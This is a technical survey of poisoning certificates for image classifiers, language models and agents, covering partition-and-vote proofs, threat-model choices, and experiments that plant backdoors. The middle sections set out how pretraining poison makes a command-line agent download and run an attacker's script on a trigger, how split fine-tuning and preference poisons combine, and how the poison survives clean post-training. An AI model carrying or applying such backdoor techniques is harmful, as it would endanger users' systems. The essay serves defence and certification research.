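# Certifying language models and reinforcement learning agents against data poisoning: what the threat model must specify

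## How poisoning certificates work for image classifiers

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. The failure may be general, as when a traffic-sign classifier makes more mistakes overall, or narrow, as when a model mislabels one particular photograph but otherwise behaves normally. In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers can poison training data because developers gather it from sources they do not control, especially the open web, and in quantities too large for anyone to review. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier work in which corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to insert a backdoor.

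Most defences filter out suspicious items or adjust training to weaken known attacks, and attackers have kept finding ways around them. A poisoning certificate is a proof that no attacker who changes at most a stated amount of training data can cause a stated failure, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. For a training set D, an input x and a number k, the certificate is usually the statement that a model trained on any dataset within k changes of D gives the same output at x as the model trained on D.

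The number k is the budget, and the certified radius at x is the largest k for which the proof holds. The radius varies by input. It may be zero for a blurry photograph of a cat and twenty for a clear photograph of a lorry, so researchers usually report a certified fraction, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and whose radius is at least k.

### The parts of a threat model

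The meaning of that statement depends on what counts as a change and who makes it, both of which the threat model specifies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a poisoning certificate, it helps to split capabilities into the data the attacker can reach, the unit of change and the budget. The table fills in the resulting five parts for the best-known certificate for images, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

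| Part | What it settles | Levine and Feizi's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Which training data the attacker can reach | The whole labelled training set |
| Unit of change | What counts as one change | Inserting or removing one labelled image |
| Budget | How many changes the attacker can make | Any number up to the radius at x |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows | No limit |
| Goal | Which failure the proof excludes | Any change in the label at x |

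Altering an image in place counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so a radius of 9 covers nine added images but only four altered ones. Placing no limit on the attacker's knowledge does not weaken the certificate, because the proof covers every dataset within the budget, including the one a perfectly informed attacker would pick. There is therefore no need to assume that the attacker doesn't know the architecture or the random seed.

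### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi's method splits the training data, trains many models and lets them vote. The plain name for it is partition and vote.

The developer first splits the training set into S disjoint parts, called shards. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an item into a number, determines each item's shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by S and take the remainder. The rule must depend only on the item itself. If the developer instead assigned images to shards in rotation, one forged image inserted at the front would push every later image into the next shard, so a single change would alter all the shards.

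Next the developer trains a separate model on each shard, after sorting the items and fixing the random seeds so that the same shard always yields the same model. No model may depend on data from another shard, but it is easy to break this rule by accident. The training code that Levine and Feizi started from computed its normalisation constants (the figures for rescaling pixel values) from the entire training set, even when the model trained on a small part of it. They called the error minor and recomputed the constants for each shard. The proof requires this correction because one altered image could otherwise have changed every model.

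At test time each model labels x, and the ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. Ties go to the label with the smaller index.

Now count. Let V1 be the votes for the winning label and V2 the votes for the runner-up. Inserting or removing one item changes the contents of one shard, hence one model, hence at most one vote. The most damaging thing that vote can do is leave the winner and join the runner-up, which lowers V1 by one and raises V2 by one. The gap closes by two. After k changes it is at least V1 − V2 − 2k, and the winner is still ahead if that number is 1 or more. So the ensemble's label at x is safe against k changes whenever

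V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1.

Labels in third place and below need no separate treatment, because they start further behind.

Suppose there are 20 shards, and 13 models vote cat, 5 vote dog and 2 vote frog. Cat leads dog by 8 votes, and the largest k with 2k + 1 ≤ 8 is 3. Three changes, each turning a cat vote into a dog vote, leave cat ahead by 10 to 8. A fourth makes it 9 to 9, and the result then depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi's exact formula takes the tie rule into account, so the radius is 4 if cat comes before dog in the label list and 3 otherwise. A unanimous vote of 20 gives a radius of 9, or 10 if the tie rule favours the winner. The radius never exceeds half the number of shards, however large the training set is.

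The condition is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, but it is pessimistic. It assumes that a single forged item can make a model output any label, when in practice a model trained on a thousand images may need many forgeries before its output changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many flipped labels each model can tolerate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 10 shards with this calculation withstood 26.5% more label flips in the median than 1,000 shards without it. The threat model only lets the attacker flip labels, however, and the main results are for networks of infinite width, where the mathematics is tractable.

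### From nine changes to twenty

Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 are dated, but they show the trade-off that every later method has. With the 50,000 training images split into 50 shards of about 1,000 each, the individual models were right 56.39% of the time and the ensemble 70.16%. The median certified radius was 9, meaning that for half the test images the ensemble's label was correct and could not have been changed by inserting or removing any nine training images, about 0.02% of the training set.

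Using more shards raises the maximum radius that can be certified but leaves each model with less training data. At 250 shards, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the median radius to 5. At 1,000 shards, the ensemble classified fewer than half the images correctly, so there was no median radius. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the same method with 1,200 shards reached a median radius of 448 at 95.85% accuracy, because an ensemble of models trained on about fifty digits each can still classify digits well. Robustness therefore depends mainly on how little data a model needs to perform well. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalizes this. If the conjecture holds, partitioning the data and voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best robustness any method could reach.

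*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) tightens the certificate by letting the training subsets overlap. The developer splits the data into S × d small pieces, copies each piece into d of S × d subsets, and trains one model per subset. Each model still trains on about 1/S of the data, and each item still reaches 1/S of the models. But an attacker who changes one item can now influence a known group of d models, and the developer can look up how that group voted. If the attacker wants to change the prediction from cat to dog, switching a cat vote to dog closes the gap by two votes, switching a frog vote closes it by one, and a model that already votes dog is no use. In the plain method, the attacker can pick k shards whose models voted cat and gain two votes from each. A group of d models with mixed votes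 seldom offers as much per model. The certificate adds up the damage from the k most damaging pieces. Relative to the number of models, this total is never more than the plain method's two votes per change, and it is often less.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how the votes are counted. When a model predicts a label outside the top two, a plain vote doesn't use its scores for those two. The run-off adds a second round between the two leading labels, in which each model's vote goes to whichever it scores higher.

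Suppose the first round is 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 5 for frog. The gap of 3 certifies a budget of just 1. If four of the five frog models score cat above dog, the second round is 13 to 7. The developer then has to rule out each route by which an attacker could win:

- Overturning the second round directly takes at least three changes, since the gap is 6.
- Knocking cat out in the first round means getting both dog and frog past it. Two changes cannot do that, but three can (6, 7 and 7).
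- Sending frog into the run-off in dog's place takes one change, but frog must then beat cat there. If five of the six dog models score cat above frog, that takes at least four.

An attacker needs at least three changes to alter the prediction, so the radius is 2. Computing the certificate takes more work than a subtraction but requires no extra training.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with S = 50. The second column gives training compute relative to plain partition and vote, and the other figures are certified fractions.

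| Method | Training cost | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | 1× | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 32× | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32× | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| 32 models per shard, with run-off | 32× | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from better voters rather than from the run-off. In that set-up, the developer trains 32 models on each shard from different random seeds and averages their scores into one vote. Rezaei and colleagues report that the run-off itself adds at most 3.70 percentage points to this set-up on CIFAR-10. The run-off's main advantage is that it requires little training. Added to plain partition and vote, it beat Finite Aggregation at budgets of 15 and above with a thirty-second of the training.

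Partitioning remains the state of the art for images, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Other proofs bound the trained parameters directly, as in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), or rely on differential privacy, a property of randomised training that limits the influence of any one item. On ImageNet, however, with 1.28 million training images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a thousand classes, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) timed ensembles of only 3 to 16 shards, and 16 shards cannot certify more than 8 changes.

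### When the data are already poisoned

The developer counts votes from models trained on the data in hand. If an attacker has already poisoned that data, the proof is about datasets near a poisoned one, and it is not obvious how that helps.

A certificate computed on a poisoned dataset can still cover the clean one, because the distance between two datasets, counted in insertions and removals, is the same in both directions. Let D be the dataset in hand and D₀ the clean one that the developer never saw. If the attacker made at most k changes to D₀, then D₀ lies within k changes of D. A certificate at x with budget k covers every dataset within k changes of D, including D₀, so an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same label at x. Ghitu and Wicker stress, for language models, that the method does not assume a clean training set.

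This is an argument about stability, the property that poisoning within the budget does not change the output at all. (Validity, the narrower promise that poisoning cannot produce an output from a stated harmful set, is a separate property.)

An attacker within the budget can never produce a false certificate, but can still remove a valid one by shrinking the gap. In the earlier vote of 13 to 5, an attacker with three changes can bring the count to 10 to 8. The label is still correct, but a developer who finds a gap of 2 cannot certify a budget of 3. A certificate with budget k is sure to survive k changes already made only if the clean gap is at least 4k + 1.

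A certificate guarantees only that the prediction matches the one the ensemble would make if trained on clean data. An ensemble trained on 50 shards of clean data mislabels about 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, and a certificate for one of those images proves that poisoning within the certified limit would not change the wrong label.

The same scheme applies to backdoors. A picture with a trigger pasted into it is another input, so the developer can count its votes and compute its radius when it arrives. If the radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the picture, trigger included, gets the same label that clean training would have produced. As Wang and Feizi point out, this protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not have fooled a clean model.

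### What the argument takes from image classification

Gosch and colleagues identified the minimum that the proof requires. They divide the data into a part known to be clean and a part that the attacker may have poisoned. The rule that assigns each suspect item to its shard must not depend on any other suspect item, so that changing one item changes a known, small number of shards. Every model can train on the clean part without invalidating the proof.

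Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can flip labels but cannot change the images. All the models then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels are split into shards. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, this version had a median radius of 392 label flips at 89.02% accuracy. The version for the general attacker, with 50 shards, had a median radius of 9 insertions or removals at 70.16% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but most of the improvement comes from the threat model's limit on which data the attacker can change.

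The theorem is general enough for other kinds of data, but image classification provides some conveniences by default that do not carry over as easily.

The dataset D is fixed before training starts and does not depend on the model, so "within k changes of D" has a clear meaning.

Each of the 20 models is trained once, from scratch. If they had all started from shared weights, and the attacker could alter the data used to train those weights, changing a single item in that data could affect all 20 votes. The certificate would then be invalid, because it relies on each change affecting at most one vote.

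An image classifier outputs one label from a short list. When twenty models choose among ten labels, their votes concentrate on a few, which creates a gap in the vote counts. Ghitu and Wicker consider a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and responses of about 100 tokens, which allows 50,000 to the power of 100 possible responses. If each distinct response counted as a label, twenty models that all gave the same advice in slightly different words would produce twenty labels with one vote each.

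Finally, the label an image classifier gives one photograph does not affect the next photograph it receives. In generated text, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a certificate for the tenth token that assumes the first nine are fixed does not apply if poisoning can change the third.

Partitioning also benefits from plentiful data. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a graph dataset where the task is to assign each node to one of seven classes. Splitting the labels into 281 shards left an average of four labelled nodes per shard, fewer than the number of classes. The proof still holds with so few labels, but there is little accuracy left to certify.

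### How language models and agents learn

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It generates text by adding a token to the input and repeating. It is trained in stages, each starting from the previous stage's final weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as starting with random parameters and training the model to predict the next token across large text corpora. This produces a base model that is fluent but not yet suited to practical jobs. All later training is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of prediction on a much smaller, curated set of prompts paired with good responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) characterises this stage as bringing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than teaching new ones.

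Preference training uses comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will like. The method then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

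The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program scores the answer, for instance by running tests on the code that the model wrote. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2 was trained this way because every prompt in the set had an unambiguous automatic check, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it adds. Developers often combine automatic checks with other kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a final stage with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, where some rewards come from automatic checks and others from a language model acting as judge.

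A finished model's training data may include web text, demonstrations, comparisons, and prompts with their checks, and "one item" means something different in each.

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in a state, which is what it can observe of its situation. It then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. One step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and the record of a whole episode is a trajectory. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and camera image, the action a motor command, and the reward a point for each parcel delivered. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The model often receives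 a reward only once the response is complete.

The source of the transitions makes a large difference to anyone writing a certificate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as a year of recorded deliveries, and this log is a dataset much like a folder of labelled pictures. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its data while it trains. *Controllable AI* defines the reinforcement-learning stage of a language model this way, as maximising expected reward over the model's own generations. An item poisoned early in such a run slightly changes the policy, the changed policy produces different text, and the model trains on that text next.

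## Choosing which training data and stages the certificate covers

A certificate for an image classifier covers one labelled dataset, but a language model is trained in stages with different datasets, so its certificate must specify which of them the attacker can poison. The base model alone can need several. *Olmo 3* lists 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for a second phase called midtraining, which focuses on areas such as mathematics and code, and 50 or 100 billion for long documents, depending on the size of the model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same three phases, followed by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

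### What a certificate for one stage leaves open

Pretraining data are the easiest to reach, because most come from the open web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then pasted poisoned comments into stored copies of such pages and ran the copies through text extraction and filters like those behind Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%. To place 250 documents, which earlier work found to be enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

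*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the datasets used in later training stages as heavily curated and often checked by hand. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often get these datasets from third parties and cannot always verify them. Each description probably fits some developers, so the threat model has to state which one applies.

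Let F(P, T, C) be the model trained on pretraining data P, fine-tuning data T and preference comparisons C. A certificate for the comparisons with budget k guarantees that F(P, T, C′) and F(P, T, C) give the same output on input x for every C′ within k changes of C. Both models are trained on the same P and T, so if P contains a backdoor, both models have it and the guarantee still holds.

Suppose 20 models, all fine-tuned from a backdoored base, answer a triggered prompt with the attacker's command. The vote is 20 to 0, so the command gets a certified radius of at least 9. The certificate is correct, since no nine changes to the comparisons would have prevented this output, but it does not protect the person whose computer runs the command.

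### One base model behind every vote

Adding the pretraining data to the list of covered datasets does not solve this, because the models in an ensemble can share a pretrained starting point. The largest ensemble that Ghitu and Wicker certified has 500 models, all fine-tuned from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, each on 100 examples of tool use. Their preference-training ensembles have 20 models and also share a starting point. One changed fine-tuning example therefore affects one vote, but one changed pretraining document can affect every vote.

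The vote arithmetic for images extends to this case. If one change can alter m votes, then k changes can close the gap by 2mk, so the certificate requires

V1 − V2 ≥ 2mk + 1.

If the shards are separate and their models share nothing, m is 1, but if the models share a base, m is S, the number of shards. The gap can never exceed S, but even k = 1 would require a gap of 2S + 1. The certified radius for the pretraining data is therefore zero at every input, even when the vote is unanimous, and adding shards does not help.

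A radius of zero means that the partition argument cannot rule out one web page flipping every vote, not that one page actually could.

In the tool-use experiment, the certificate covers the 50,000 tool-use examples that Ghitu and Wicker added, but not the web text or the earlier fine-tuning data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on that model family, the 1B model's developers fine-tuned it on 866,138 prompts before preference training and reinforcement learning. For their preference-training experiments, Ghitu and Wicker state that the guarantees apply only to manipulation of the preference data.

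Other methods of proof have the same limit when they start from a trained model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds the trained parameters instead of counting votes, includes an experiment on medical images. The base model learned three of four classes, and the certificate covered fine-tuning on the fourth. The proof covers only fine-tuning runs that start from this base model, so it does not cover poisoning of the data used to train it.

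The models in an ensemble can soundly share a base model if the pretraining data are clean, since Gosch and colleagues showed that every member can train on data known to be clean. The developer then has to defend that assumption, often by arguing that clean post-training would remove any poisoning from web data.

### Poison that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of the open Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or the chat format of the finished product, cannot choose where in the training order the documents fall, and has no access to later stages. The researchers then used supervised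 fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run.

The attacker wants the agent to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appears. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type in a normal request. The rare-string trigger is a run of unusual characters that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. In the most effective design, the poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and commit messages, stating that the command should be run when the trigger appears.

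The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contained the command. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

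| Trigger | Model | Pass@32 after pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
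| Rare string | 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The results behind these averages vary widely across runs and prompts. The 1.7B model's final figure for the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs. If the 4B models had been equally likely to produce the command on every prompt with the rare string, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, which suggests that the backdoor works fairly often on a few prompts and never on most.

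Fine-tuning on clean data activated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model seldom produces the command because it has not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. A developer who tests the base model may find almost no sign of the backdoor, then activate it by fine-tuning on trustworthy data. Ordinary testing of the finished agent would not help much either. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

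Poisoning fewer documents weakens the attack considerably. In a single 4B run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the tokens), the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts.

### Attacks spread over two stages

Sanderson and colleagues studied the stages that Hu and colleagues kept clean. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of these examples (90) was enough to make the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced that compliance rate to nearly zero, whether it used DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that here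 trains the model against a reward model.

The researchers then also poisoned the preference data, swapping the preferred and rejected responses wherever the trigger appeared. They describe the two poisons as additive under DPO. On the 1.7B model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone had no effect after DPO, while the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time when 1.5% of the preference pairs alone were poisoned. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs together raised this to 100%.

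Sanderson and colleagues count that last split as the same total budget of 1.5%, but this adds percentages of different datasets. Half a per cent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while the number of examples in 1% of the preference pairs depends on the size of that dataset. The experiment shows that the poisons reinforce each other, but not that an attacker with a fixed number of items should divide them between the datasets.

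With PPO, the attack needs both poisons. On its own, poisoning the fine-tuning data had almost no effect after clean PPO, and swapping 5% of the preference pairs had almost none either. Together they succeeded on the larger models, but the attack failed on the 1.7B model even with 10% of the pairs swapped. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because an audit that tests each stage separately finds both threats negligible. The order of stages also matters. A clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO suppressed the backdoor, and PPO did not revive it.

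In these experiments both poisons used the same trigger, as they would if one attacker reached both datasets or two attackers coordinated. Independent attackers with different triggers gained much less from each other. When Sanderson and colleagues used both triggers together after DPO, the result was close to that of the preference-stage trigger alone. A worst-case certificate should therefore treat all the poison as the work of one attacker with a joint budget.

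Certifying the stages one at a time does not give such a guarantee. Suppose the data in hand are clean, and the developer certifies T while holding C fixed, then C while holding T fixed. The certificates compare F(P, T, C) with F(P, T′, C) and with F(P, T, C′). Neither covers F(P, T′, C′), where both datasets have changed. In the PPO experiments, the larger models refused when at most one of the two datasets had changed, but complied when both had.

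If both datasets are already poisoned and either poison is enough by itself to produce the attacker's output, cleaning only one dataset leaves that output in place. Both certificates therefore hold for an output that clean training would not have produced.

### Why some backdoors fade

Clean preference training removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments but left the one in Hu and colleagues' almost untouched. Both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The poison entered at different stages in the two studies, but an earlier experiment suggests that the planted behaviour matters more to whether a backdoor survives.

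Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four kinds of attack, then gave every model the same clean fine-tuning and DPO, again including HH-RLHF. The three attacks that still had a measurable effect afterwards made the model produce gibberish on a trigger, repeat its private instructions on a trigger, or favour a particular product or false claim. The fourth, which made the model answer harmful requests on a trigger, did not persist. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so it directly opposes the fourth attack but has little bearing on the other three. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor was also of a kind that safety training opposes, but nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the planted rule about file paths and commands.

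This is the best explanation available, but it is not settled. Zhang and colleagues note that their models often produced incoherent text when the trigger accompanied a harmful request, so the models may have been too weak to carry out that attack. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training. The "near zero" rate in Sanderson and colleagues' results counts only one attempt per prompt. Allowing the attacker 32 attempts can turn a Pass@1 of 0.1% into a Pass@32 of 2.1%.

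The form of the poison also matters. When Hu and colleagues used mock conversations demonstrating the behaviour instead of documents stating the rule, final success for the ordinary string on the 4B model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but leave a stated fact uncorrected.

Model size does not reliably predict how much of a poisoning effect survives fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with comments favouring one company over another, and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

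More clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 600 poisoned examples that tied a persona to the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the models showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000 added, the rate was 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for another, though these runs also trained for more steps. The increase required clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data almost eliminated the persona. None of these experiments yields a bound on how much poison survives, so a proof cannot assume that clean post-training removes any of it.

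### Carrying each shard through every stage

If the shared base is the problem, the developer could do without one. A hash would assign every item in every dataset to one of S shards, and each shard would go through the whole sequence alone. Its model would pretrain on its own documents, fine-tune on its own demonstrations and learn preferences from its own comparisons. A change at any stage would then alter one model and therefore one vote. If the attacker makes a changes to the pretraining data, b to the fine-tuning data and c to the comparisons, the output is safe whenever

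V1 − V2 ≥ 2(a + b + c) + 1.

This is a joint certificate, and it covers combined attacks without special treatment. If a poisoned demonstration and a poisoned comparison work only together, they must be in the same shard to have an effect. The attacker then wins one vote with two changes, and the formula already allows for two.

Pretraining takes most of the compute. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4B model in 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours, while all their post-training took about 100. Pretraining one shared base and post-training an ensemble of 20 models from it would take around 3,750 processor-hours. Running the full pipeline 20 times would take around 36,600, and would require 2 trillion tokens of text to give each model its own 100 billion.

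The developer could instead split the original 100 billion tokens into 20 parts, which requires no extra text. Each model would then train on 5 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so that amount suits a model with 250 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model Hu and colleagues trained.

Even then, 20 shards can certify at most 9 or 10 changes. Covering the 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest dose would take a gap of 5,001 votes, and so at least 5,001 shards. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens into that many shards would leave about 1.2 billion tokens in each, enough for a model of 60 million parameters. Full separation makes it possible to certify pretraining data, but only against far fewer changes than known attacks make.

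A developer can compromise by using fewer bases than models. Suppose 20 models start from 4 separately pretrained bases, with 5 models on each. One pretraining change can alter 5 votes, and one fine-tuning change can alter 1. A unanimous vote then certifies the prediction against one pretraining change together with four fine-tuning changes, or against nine fine-tuning changes alone. The developer pays for 4 pretraining runs and raises the pretraining radius from 0 to 1.

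### Shared steps that undo the separation

Training models separately gives no protection against poisoning if the developer prepares their data jointly. Levine and Feizi had to recompute normalisation constants for this reason. Language-model developers routinely share much larger steps between models.

Deduplication, for example, can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) added 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image to a dataset, each similar to the original but not to one another. The software removed the near-duplicates only when the original was present, so two datasets that differed in one image before deduplication differed in 256 afterwards. In one test, the training method's nominal privacy loss was 1, but the true figure for the whole system was at least 7.5.

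In a partitioned ensemble, the hash would scatter those 256 images across the shards, so a single change could alter all 20 votes. Developers of language models also delete passages that recur across documents, which creates the same dependence. Assigning items to shards first and then deduplicating within each shard avoids this problem. Exact copies are still removed, because the hash depends only on content and so puts them in the same shard. Near-copies in different shards remain, which lowers data quality somewhat but does not affect the certificate's soundness.

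Learned quality filters are safe under narrower conditions. Graf and colleagues' filters include a trained classifier that scores each document against a threshold. If the developer fixes the classifier and threshold in advance, using trusted data, each document passes or fails regardless of the others. If the developer trains the classifier on text that the attacker can reach, one change may shift scores throughout the corpus. Tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, create the same problem when developers build them from the training data. A filter that keeps a fixed number of top-scoring documents causes a smaller problem. One inserted page pushes out one other, so a change can affect two shards, and m is 2.

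Synthetic data can carry the effects of poisoning from one training stage to another. The preference data described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* include responses sampled from development versions of the model after supervised fine-tuning. A changed fine-tuning example could alter the development model's responses, and through them every shard of the preference data. For that example to affect only one vote, each pipeline would have to generate its own responses. Developers also use language models to rewrite web text, but this does not reliably remove poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

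A shared reward model has the same effect as a shared base model. If it learns from all the comparisons, one swapped pair can change the rewards in every pipeline, and the certified radius for preference data drops to zero. Each shard therefore needs its own reward model, trained only on that shard's comparisons. Hu and colleagues had 9,369 preference pairs for DPO, and splitting a set of that size 20 ways would leave about 470 per shard. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids preference labels, but the threat model must still list its prompts and checks. An outside model that writes or grades training data for every shard is acceptable only if the threat model lists that model's training data as clean.

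## Counting what the attacker may change

Besides listing the datasets an attacker can reach, the threat model must specify how much of each the attacker can change. For images, the obvious unit is one labelled picture. Changes to text can be counted in several units, so how much a budget of 250 lets the attacker change depends on the unit.

| Unit | What one change covers | Who easily exceeds a small budget |
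|---|---|---|
| Token | One word or fragment | Anyone who can add a page |
| Document | A whole page, post or training example | The owner of a large website |
| Preference pair | A prompt, two responses and the label | An annotator who labels thousands of pairs |
| Contributor | Everything one person wrote or labelled | Someone with many accounts |
| Web domain | Everything served from one domain | Someone who buys many domains or comments on other people's |

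Agents' logs raise the same choice between whole trajectories and single transitions.

Changes to pretraining and fine-tuning data are usually counted in documents. This count doesn't limit how potent the attacker can make each document, and potency varies a lot. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned fine-tuning, attacks with ten poisoned examples succeeded 57.7% of the time when each example mentioned the attacker's target five times, and 26.0% when each mentioned it once. Partition and vote already accounts for this by treating every changed document as the worst case.

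Hu and colleagues set their attacker's budget in tokens. The apparent precision of this limit doesn't improve a certificate based on voting, because an attacker with 1,000 tokens could write one long page or change a single word in each of 1,000 pages. The developer would therefore have to certify at least 1,000 document changes. A token budget helps only if some other proof bounds how much a small edit can change a trained model.

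### An attacker who owns the website

Counting documents works badly when one person controls many of them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten datasets, most of them with captions, that store the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one decides what later downloaders receive from it. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 of its 408 million images.

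Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a local copy and did not poison any public dataset. Replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets later adopted integrity checks, which let downloaders detect when an image has changed since the dataset was published.

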